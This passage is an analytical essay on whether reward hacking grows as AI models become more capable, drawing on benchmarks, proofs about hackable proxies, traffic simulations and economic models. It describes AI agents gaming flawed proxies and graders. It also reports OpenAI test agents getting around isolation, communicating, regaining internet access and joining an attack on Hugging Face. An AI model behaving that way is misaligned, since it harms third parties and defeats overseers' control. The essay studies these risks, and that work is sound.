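Hardening reduced the average rate by more than the hard tasks had raised it, so developers may be able to give models harder work without getting more reward hacking. But the 0.8% rate after hardening is an average over all models and tasks, so it does not show whether models still exploited hard tasks more often than standard ones. Thaman also expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits, which the fixed rules might not flag. The study's newest models date from 2025, so it provides no direct evidence about later models.

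### A better model with a higher rate

A model that behaves better on every kind of task can still misbehave more often overall. Suppose a company uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, and 10% of the tasks it assigns are hard. The company then switches to Claude Opus 4.5, finds that it can handle much more, and raises the share of hard tasks to 80%. The exploit rates below are from Thaman's benchmark, but the shares of hard tasks are invented.

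| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on standard tasks | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Rate on hard tasks | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Share of hard tasks | 10% | 80% |
| Overall rate | 0.88% | 0.96% |

The overall rates are weighted averages:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2: 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 3.4% = 0.88%
- Claude Opus 4.5: 0.2 × 0.0% + 0.8 × 1.2% = 0.96%

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. On the company's old mix of tasks, Opus 4.5 would have had a rate of 0.12%, about a seventh of its predecessor's, but the harder work more than cancels that improvement. The two overall rates would be equal if hard tasks made up about 73% of Opus 4.5's work.

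The company still has no reason to switch back. With 80% hard tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 would have a reward hacking rate of 2.84%, three times that of Opus 4.5. The fixed test correctly identified the better model. But the company would be wrong to expect a seventh as much reward hacking and reduce its checks to match.

With only these two levels of difficulty, the overall rate for Opus 4.5 cannot exceed 1.2%. It could go higher if people gave the model tasks harder than any in the benchmark. But the sample is small, so the model's true rate on the hard tasks may be lower than 1.2%, and then the reversal might disappear.

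### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Harder tasks may change the kind of mistakes a model makes as well as the number. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined whether models fail consistently or inconsistently in *The Hot Mess of AI*. A clock that is always ten minutes slow fails consistently, and anyone who knows this can correct for it, while a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow fails inconsistently. The team wanted to know which kind of failure to expect from advanced AI, because a system that competently pursued the wrong goal should make consistent errors.

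In most of their experiments, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. The team defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

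A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time. A value of 1 means its average answer is right and all its error is scatter.

For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version based on probabilities. Let *y* be the correct answer, *f* the probabilities a model gives to the options on one attempt, and *f̄* a kind of average of *f* over many attempts. The expected error is then

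*D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term plays the part of bias² and the second is the variance. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger one has 10 and 30. The larger model's total error is 40 instead of 100, and its answers are less scattered, but its error-incoherence is 75% instead of 50%.

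The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these, failures were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, but difficulty was not the whole explanation, because long attempts were less consistent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate.

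The team studied model size using the Qwen3 family, which has models of up to 32 billion parameters. They sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models performed better overall. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the team describes the second trend as noisy.

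The difference came mainly from variance. Bias fell with model size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. The team saw a related pattern in small models it trained to imitate a step-by-step search for a function's lowest point. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to follow it through many steps.

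A developer who studied a model's failures only on easy tasks could therefore choose the wrong remedy for hard ones. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging can help with an exam question, but not with an irreversible action, such as sending a payment. It would also do little to correct a model that takes the same shortcut on every attempt, since that is a consistent error.

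Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the result is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified training goals that differ from what people want, where they expect bias to dominate. Their own tasks had clear right answers, so their conclusion is weaker for tasks with a poor proxy, such as Thaman's.

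Critics also dispute the link between inconsistent errors and the absence of a goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A thief who robs a different shop every week is unpredictable but always has the same aim. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the paper's single measure of incoherence combines failures with different causes and remedies.

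According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the results could also have an explanation unrelated to the particular models. That would undermine conclusions about the models' goals, but easy questions would still be no better a guide to the errors models make on hard ones.

### Whether relative difficulty stays constant

An optimist can reply that hard tasks become easier as models become more capable, just as long division is difficult for a child but trivial for an accountant. If a stronger model's new tasks are as easy for it as the old tasks were for its predecessor, the rate of misbehaviour may not change.

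People may keep relative difficulty constant through how they choose tasks. Suppose managers give a model a task only if they expect it to succeed 80% of the time. As models improve, the managers will choose longer tasks, but the tasks will stay about equally hard for the model that gets them.

METR's method offers a way to express this. It fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of a task's length in human time. If *D* is the length of the task and *C* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

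chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*D*/*C*)^*k*)

where *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is the same for all models, only the ratio *D*/*C* matters. A model with a one-hour horizon would be as likely to succeed at a half-hour task as a model with a 16-hour horizon would be at an eight-hour task.

Some evidence supports the reply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. In Thaman's results, Opus 4.5 exploited hard tasks (1.2%) only slightly more often than the older GPT-4o exploited standard ones (0.9%).

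People's ambitions for models may rise faster than the models' abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that this gap is growing. If he is right, managers who choose tasks by METR's time horizons will assign work that is harder each year relative to the models' abilities, without noticing.

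Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily for longer ones. Progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

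Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Researchers could therefore track changes in *D*/*C* more reliably than measure its value at any one time.

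But length is only one part of difficulty. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and most of its tasks are neater than real jobs. People could keep *D*/*C* constant while giving models messier work.

Even if the relative difficulty of tasks stays constant, the rate of misbehaviour per task might rise, because longer tasks have more steps. If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a shortcut at each step, it has about a 1.2% chance of taking at least one in a 12-step task and a 21% chance in a 230-step task. To keep the rate per task the same, the rate per step would have to fall about as fast as the tasks lengthen.

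Researchers could test the optimist's reply by giving several generations of models tasks at many levels of difficulty and recording how often each model succeeded honestly and how often it misbehaved. If models with equal success rates misbehaved equally often, however long the tasks were, relative difficulty would be the right thing to measure. Thaman's results don't allow this comparison because they break down exploit rates, but not success rates, by standard and hard tasks.

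Companies would also have to publish how their mix of tasks changes from one model to the next. They could report the share of work, the success rate and the misbehaviour rate for each level of difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models, so a shift from one job to the other would change the average success rate even if the agents stayed the same. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed the tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

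## The premise that the available actions stay the same

A developer may give a stronger AI system the same tasks and permissions as its predecessor and expect it to be just as safe. This assumes that two systems with the same permissions can take the same actions. If the stronger system can do more, its rate of misbehaviour *q* may rise because it has more ways to misbehave, and the average loss *L* may rise because some of those ways do more damage.

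### Three kinds of available action

"Action space" can mean any of three things:

- the actions a developer grants, such as reading a folder or sending an email
- the actions within the system's skill
- the actions its search can discover, whether by reasoning, trial and error or training

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to make a budget spreadsheet balance and lets it edit any cell. A weak assistant can correct a mistyped number. A stronger one with the same permission can repair formulas across twenty linked sheets. It may also discover that typing the expected total over the formula makes the sheet balance at once.

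The number of possible plans can also grow without any new permission. If an assistant has ten commands, there are 1,000 sequences of three commands and a million sequences of six. An assistant that can plan six commands ahead has a thousand times as many plans as one that can plan only three. Most of the six-command plans would be useless, but a developer who has tested only three-command plans knows little about them.

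Writers on AI governance often use "affordances" for what a system's surroundings let it do. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines them as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to an AI system, following *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. This definition covers opportunities that nobody meant to provide, such as a security flaw, as well as permissions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, instead counts an agent's components and design as affordances and executing code as a capability. It recommends assessing agents by their capabilities rather than their specific tools.

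### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A larger action space would do no harm if the proxy ranked every new option correctly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out how strict this requirement is.

They call a complete rule for what to do in each situation a policy. Let *R* be a policy's average true reward, which reflects what people want, and *P* its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some *A* and *B* for which

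*P*(*B*) > *P*(*A*) and *R*(*B*) < *R*(*A*)

so that switching from *A* to *B* raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no sequence of improvements in the proxy can ever make the true reward worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's reward are unhackable. Although the proxy is incomplete, it never gives a worse set of rooms a higher reward than a better one.

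That safety depends on the robot having only eight policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean. Suppose it can also act at random. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, its average proxy reward and average true reward are both 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, even though the rewards for each room haven't changed.

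Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. A proxy that ranked every policy as the true reward does would be as hard to write as the true reward, and a proxy that gave every policy the same score would be useless.

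The proof is short if the system can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. (If the two rewards had no best policy or no worst policy in common, they would already be hackable.) On each reward, every other policy is as good as some weighting of the coin. Suppose a policy matches a 60% chance of the best policy on the true reward, but a 70% chance on the proxy. A coin with a 65% chance would do better on the true reward and worse on the proxy, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues needed a longer proof for policies that have no memory of an initial coin toss, but they reached the same result, which also holds if the comparison is limited to policies that score almost as well as the best one.

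If a system has only a finite number of policies, then for any true reward there is usually an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and still distinguishes between some of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that the original theorem needs an exception for cases where the visit counts for all the policies lie on one straight line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each situation. The counts for two policies always lie on one line, for example, and a proxy can only rank the two as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rank them equally.

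The theorem for finite sets shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so the proxy a developer has written may still be hackable.

### Adding one option

An invented example shows the effect of a larger set of policies. Each policy has two scores, the true reward followed by the proxy. If a system can choose only among (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), optimising the proxy is safe because every increase in the proxy also increases the true reward. If the system becomes able to follow a fourth policy that scores (0, 4), optimising the proxy selects the policy with the lowest true reward.

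| Available policies | Is the pair unhackable? | Policy with the highest proxy | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) | Yes | (3, 3) | 3 |
| The same, plus (0, 4) | No | (0, 4) | 0 |
| The same, plus (0, 4) and (5, 5) | No | (5, 5) | 5 |

The proxy still scores the first three policies exactly as it did before. The guarantee failed because it covered only those three.

Adding policies to a set can destroy the guarantee but can never restore it. A pair of rewards is hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in the set in opposite ways, and adding policies doesn't remove that pair. The last row still contains (3, 3) and (0, 4), so a system that climbs from one policy to the next could still go from 3 to 0. Removing policies can restore the guarantee, and in this example the developer need only remove (0, 4).

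The last row also shows that a system can lose the guarantee and still get a good result. A system that always found the highest proxy score would choose (5, 5) and do better than it could with any of the original three policies. An optimist can therefore argue that stronger systems will gain good options along with the bad ones, and that some of the good ones will score higher.

Skalse and colleagues similarly concede that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A system may never find the bad policy. If it is one plan in a million, a system that tries 1,000 plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and one that tries a million has about a 63% chance. Both systems have the same set of plans and differ only in how much they search.

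They also say their definition is arguably too strict. It treats any loss of true reward as a failure, whether tiny or disastrous. It also treats a policy scoring (4, 0) as a failure, although a system that pursues the proxy is unlikely to choose it. They give the example of a robot, which is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) uses a looser definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If (2, 2) were the reference policy and the proxy met the correlation condition, adding (0, 4) would make the proxy hackable, and then adding (5, 5) would make it no longer hackable. So the rule that a larger set can't restore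 safety applies to the strict guarantee, but not to every reasonable idea of safety.

### Stronger agents in four simulations

Whether trained systems find the bad policies is an empirical question. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic attempt to test whether stronger systems find more of them. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulations: controlling cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules during the COVID pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy by reinforcement learning and then measured the true reward. Depending on the simulation, the largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

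| Simulation | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a side road. The aim was to shorten the average journey, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller models merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the models stopped their own cars on the side road and left them there. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered the stopped cars and no longer had to slow down. The journeys of the passengers in the stopped cars became extremely long.

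Every model in that simulation could have stopped its car, since stopping takes little skill and the larger models had no extra permissions. But only the larger models found that stopping was to their advantage.

Pan and colleagues also varied the actions available to the model. They kept the traffic model the same size and rounded its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number they varied. Smaller numbers gave the model finer control of the car. As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly level but the true reward fell, so someone monitoring only the proxy would have missed the harm.

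The proxies were not obviously bad, since in most cases they correlated positively with the true reward, even under the trained policies that exploited them. The sudden drops were also hard to detect. The team tested several automatic detectors that compared an agent's behaviour with that of a smaller, trusted agent, and each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

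Whether some of the results count as failures depends on what one accepts as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both infections and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because early restrictions may be politically unpopular. In the glucose simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted against them because the true reward was based on the cost to a poorer patient. A public health official or a doctor might prefer the larger agents in both cases, but the traffic results are harder to dispute.

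Riverraid provides a real counterexample. One proxy rewarded the agent for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more, although some exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start. Under the other Riverraid proxy, increasing model size did no harm but longer training eventually did, so whether scaling an agent is safe can depend on what is scaled.

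These were small agents in simulations, and the researchers chose proxies they knew were flawed. Later work on language models partly supports their findings. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in one programming environment, where visible reward hacking appeared only in models that could also predict what the flawed grader would accept. The hacking was substantial at 7 billion parameters and greater at 14 billion, though safety training could partly suppress it. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the gap between proxy and real improvement widened when agents could take more steps. Extra steps give an agent more chances to search, even if every step uses the same tools.

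Two reviews are more cautious. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that in large models the failure "rarely looks like total task collapse". Instead, the models learn to look good under evaluation, which is more like the gradual failures of human staff than like cars stranded on a side road. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that proxies and goals diverge in particular settings, but it does not infer a general effect of scale from differences in reward hacking between models. The models being compared usually differ in their training too, as DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero did in Thaman's benchmark. There is good evidence that more search can turn a harmless proxy into a harmful one, but it doesn't show that this usually happens as models grow.

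### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers who discover a policy like (0, 4) can forbid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that this may achieve very little, because a system that would have taken the forbidden action will choose the most similar one still allowed.

His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people with their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and they ban every drug on the official list. Next it thinks of inventing a drug that isn't on the list, then of paying people to administer heroin, then of advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After each ban the AI behaves well for a while, until its growing abilities make another option possible.

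In the invented example, suppose the developer bans the policy that scores (0, 4), but a slightly different policy scores (0, 3.9). The system will choose that policy because its proxy score is still above 3. The bans work only if every remaining policy with a proxy score above 3 is also good. If the system keeps finding new policies, the developer has to keep checking them.

Yudkowsky gives three conditions for the problem to recur:

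1. The system searches for whatever best meets its criterion, so blocking one answer leads it to another.
2. The options are too rich for anyone to list all the close substitutes.
3. The system's criterion doesn't fully capture what people value.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because a program forbidden to play in the centre has no almost-central square to use instead. Chess fails the third because winning can be defined exactly, even though nobody can list all the good moves. Human law often meets all three conditions. For example, when a government closes a tax loophole, some accountants look for the closest legal alternative.

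A commenter replied that sensible developers would never build a system to "maximize X" with ad hoc penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". On this view, the argument refutes one bad design and has little bearing on others. Yudkowsky answered that they might disagree at root about whether advanced systems will search a rich set of options for the maximum of anything. He expected such systems to do so even if they were designed not to.

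Another reply draws on the competence argument. A model that understands why its developers banned heroin can see that the same reason applies to cocaine. Yudkowsky accepts that a system with a complete grasp of human values would need only one instruction to avoid everything of low value. But the earlier objection still applies, because a model can understand the purpose of a ban without respecting it.

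### Agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks and meant each agent to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a METR report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had still communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though agents recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. By pooling their work, the agents also achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so increasing the number of agents can also expand the actions available to them.

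According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of its training environments, but agents found ways to get both. After OpenAI repaired part of its infrastructure in early July, the agents regained both within days.

The incident shows that a system can discover actions well beyond those its developer meant to allow. It doesn't show how often this happens, because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, the tasks called for hacking skill, and many of them were impossible to solve honestly. The company reports that the reward hacks it observes have become more complex as its models have become more capable, but it doesn't compare weaker and stronger models under the same restrictions.

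### Holding permissions fixed by decision

Developers can reply that they choose what access to give an AI system. They can't easily stop tasks from getting harder once customers want harder work done, but nobody has to connect an agent to a bank account. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that developers can control affordances now. An AI system may be able to write a persuasive email, but it can't send one without access to an email service. For actions that depend on access in this way, developers can make the premise true by not granting new access.

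This reply is good when the barrier is firm and few actions are permitted. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky similarly favours restricting an AI to approved strategies over banning specific ones. Suppose a customer service system can send only ten approved messages. Its developers can compare all 45 pairs and check whether the proxy ever ranks the worse message higher. If the system can instead combine ten kinds of action freely over 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ possible plans, which is too many to compare.

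Developers can also limit the search. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of policies or the optimisation. One alternative they mention is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of ordinary plans instead of taking the top one. If one plan in a million is harmful and has the highest proxy score, a system that takes the top plan will always choose it, while a system that picks at random from the top 1% will choose it once in 10,000 times.

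Each of these limits makes the system less useful. A quantilizer passes over the best honest plan as often as the harmful one. A customer service system with ten messages can't help a customer whose problem is unusual, and an agent without internet access can't look up a new regulation. The loss is smallest when the blocked actions have no honest use. Thaman's hardened sandbox, for instance, removed most of the reward hacking and left the share of tasks solved almost unchanged. The loss is largest when the same action has both honest and harmful uses, as sending email does. The developer then has to give up some of the usefulness that made the stronger system worth building.

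Permissions can also change after the developer has set them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. Users may also grant more permissions without being manipulated, because an assistant that can book a flight saves them more time than one that can only suggest it.

Even if a developer never adds a permission, a more capable model may still gain new actions by getting around the barriers that confine it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was building more isolated sandboxes and further restricting internet access, which strengthens barriers its agents had already gotten around. Whether the new barriers hold depends on the skill and persistence of the models behind them, so a test with one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. To rely on fixed permissions, a developer would have to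 retest the barriers with each new model and give that model enough time and computing power to search for a way out.

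## The premise that harmful shortcuts do not multiply

A system can gain many actions without gaining a shortcut. Suppose a payroll assistant learns to pay staff in forty more currencies. If someone still compares every payment with the employee's contract, none of the new actions lets the assistant look successful while paying the wrong amount. But a single new permission, to edit the file that holds its own test results, would give it a shortcut on every task.

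The size of the action space therefore matters less than the number of shortcuts (actions that score well without doing the intended task) relative to what the overseers' checks cover. People who expect a low rate of misbehaviour to persist usually assume that the number of shortcuts stays the same or that the checks keep up with it. If shortcuts multiply faster than checks, the system has more chances to take one, which can raise *q* in the formula for uncaught harm. Overseers may also notice a smaller share of the shortcuts, which raises *m*.

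An AI system can have more shortcuts available without taking them more often or doing more damage with each. A house with twice as many unlocked windows is easier to enter, but the number of burglaries also depends on the burglars, and the loss depends on what they find inside.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI developers did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Extra pay for a measured task draws the employee's attention away from the others.

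Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. One teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage. Employers can also restrict what employees do at work, or put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

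### The five axioms

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied this model to AI. The employer becomes the developer, the employee becomes an AI agent, and the pay becomes the score used in training. They start from five axioms, which they hoped no alignment researcher would deny:

1. Work has at least two dimensions of quality, such as speed and security.
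2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. If the agent can combine *T* tools, the number of dimensions is at least *T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2, where *α* is a constant greater than 0 and no greater than 1.

The last axiom counts one dimension for using each tool correctly and one for each pair of tools that interact. For example, an agent that can use a search tool and an email tool correctly may still email the search results to the wrong person. *T* tools form *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs, and *α* is the share of pairs that interact.

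Let *w* be how much the developer values a dimension and *r* how much the evaluation rewards it. The agent acts as if each dimension had the following weight:

- *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − *λ*)*w* if it does not

Here *λ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's actual values, drives the agent. Under this rule and the first four axioms, the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that nobody checks, and the overall result is worse than the best possible with the same effort (Proposition 1).

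Suppose a coding agent has 100 hours to divide between speed, which the developer tests, and security, which the developer does not. Quality on each is the square root of the hours spent, and the developer values both equally, so the best division is 50 hours each. If *λ* is 0.5 and both *w* and *r* are 1, speed has a weight of 1 and security 0.5, so the agent spends 80 hours on speed and 20 on security. Total quality falls by only 5%, from 14.1 to 13.4. With *λ* at 0.9, security gets one hour and total quality falls by 23%.

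The distortion may be unavoidable under these axioms, but it can be small, and it need not make a stronger agent worse. If the first agent had 400 hours, it would spend 80 on security, more than the ideal agent would spend with 100 hours. Neglect of this kind is also milder than much of what people call reward hacking, since it is more like the teacher who skips creative writing than the one who hands out the answers.

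### Coverage as tools multiply

Proposition 2 concerns what happens as an agent gets more tools. Wang and Huang assume that each check costs at least some fixed amount and that the budget for checks grows more slowly than *T*². They conclude that:

- the share of dimensions that the checks cover tends to zero
- the uncovered share tends to one
- with enough tools, the distortion exceeds that of any system with a given, smaller uncovered share.

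Their reason is that connecting each new tool takes about the same amount of work, but testing how it interacts with the existing tools takes more work as the number of tools grows.

Suppose one pair of tools in ten interacts, so *α* = 0.1, and the developer writes one check per tool. Coverage is then at most

*T* / (*T* + 0.1 × *T*(*T* − 1)/2)

| Tools | Quality dimensions | Checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
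| 10 | 14.5 | 10 | 69% |
| 100 | 595 | 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 1,000 | 2% |

The developer has kept the number of checks in proportion to the number of tools, yet the unchecked dimensions rise from 4.5 to 495 as the tools increase from 10 to 100. To keep coverage at 69% with 100 tools, the developer would need about 410 checks, or roughly four per tool, which may be practical. Knowing that coverage approaches zero in the limit is little help in estimating how much checking an agent with a realistic number of tools would need.

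### Whether the growth rates are right

The fifth axiom also assumes proportionality, because it holds *α* constant as tools are added. With an *α* of 0.1, the average number of others each tool interacts with rises from 0.9 with 10 tools to 9.9 with 100. If that average stayed at 0.9, 100 tools would produce only 45 interactions, and coverage would stay at 69%.

A developer might achieve this by applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea of separate jobs. Ten agents with ten tools each would have 45 interacting pairs of tools among them if they could not use one another's work. The developer would lose any benefits of the other combinations, and the Hugging Face incident showed that agents meant to work alone may find ways to communicate.

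The axiom could also be too optimistic, since it counts only pairs of tools. Ten tools form 120 groups of three, and 100 tools form 161,700. If even a small share of those groups caused problems that no pair causes, coverage would fall faster than in the table.

A count of dimensions also doesn't measure how much harm each can do. An agent that uses a calendar and a calculator badly may miscount someone's hours, while one that combines medical records with email may expose thousands of patients' private information. A developer who tests the dangerous combinations first could cover most of the possible harm with 17% of the dimensions, and a developer who covers 99% could still miss the most dangerous combination.

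The cost of checks may also change, since AI systems can write them. If checks became ten times cheaper, the same budget would cover all 595 dimensions at 100 tools, but only about 20% of the dimensions at 1,000. A single improvement would therefore only delay the fall in coverage. If the budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, preventing that fall would require the cost of each check to keep dropping roughly as fast as the number of tools rises.

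One precaution can also block many shortcuts. For example, moving a grader out of an agent's reach blocks every shortcut that depends on editing the grader. Thaman's hardened sandbox relied on a few such precautions. Wang and Huang's fixed cost per dimension leaves out the savings from these precautions.

### A missing step in the proof

The claim that distortion eventually exceeds any earlier level does not follow from Proposition 1. Wang and Huang cite it as proof that distortion grows as coverage falls, but it shows only that some distortion exists. If the evaluation covered nothing, every dimension would have the weight (1 − *λ*)*w*, so the agent would value the dimensions in the same proportions as the developer does, and there would be no distortion.

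Extending the earlier example shows what is missing. Here, every dimension is equally valuable, quality is again the square root of effort, and *λ* is 0.5. The table gives the share of the best possible quality lost under two assumptions about the reward.

| Tools | Coverage | Loss if each check keeps the same weight | Loss if unchecked dimensions' reward moves to checked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
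| 10 | 69% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 17% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.9% | 73% |

In the third column, each checked dimension always has a reward weight of 1. With 1,000 tools, the checks affect so little of the work that the agent's own values determine almost all of it, and the loss nearly disappears. In the last column, the average reward weight across all dimensions stays at 1, so each check carries more weight as coverage falls. This is closer to a test suite, where a program that passes every test gets full marks however few tests there are. The agent then puts most of its effort into the few dimensions that are checked.

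The result therefore needs another premise about how the reward changes as the number of tools grows. The worrying version is plausible, but the axioms don't establish it. Quality also can't fall by more than 100% of its best possible value, so the paper's statement that hacking grows "without bound" can't apply to this measure of loss.

### One score for everything

A developer might avoid counting interactions by asking one evaluator to judge the whole job. Wang and Huang reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback. They argue that it leaves the agent unconstrained in every other dimension and controls only 1/*N* of the quality space, where *N* is the number of dimensions.

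But a single score can summarise many dimensions. If the score equalled the developer's true objective, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort without distortion. The number of scores matters less than whether each aspect of the work gets its proper weight. The paper's second axiom is supposed to allow any form of evaluation, but its weighting rule excludes a properly weighted score by giving some dimensions no weight.

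A shop owner faces the same choice. The owner can check the displays, the stock and the staff, or can charge a manager a fixed rent and let the manager keep the profit. Profit is a single number, but it gives the manager a reason to care about everything that affects it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this solution doesn't work when nobody can observe the employer's true benefit well enough. For instance, this year's profit may not reflect damage to the shop's reputation.

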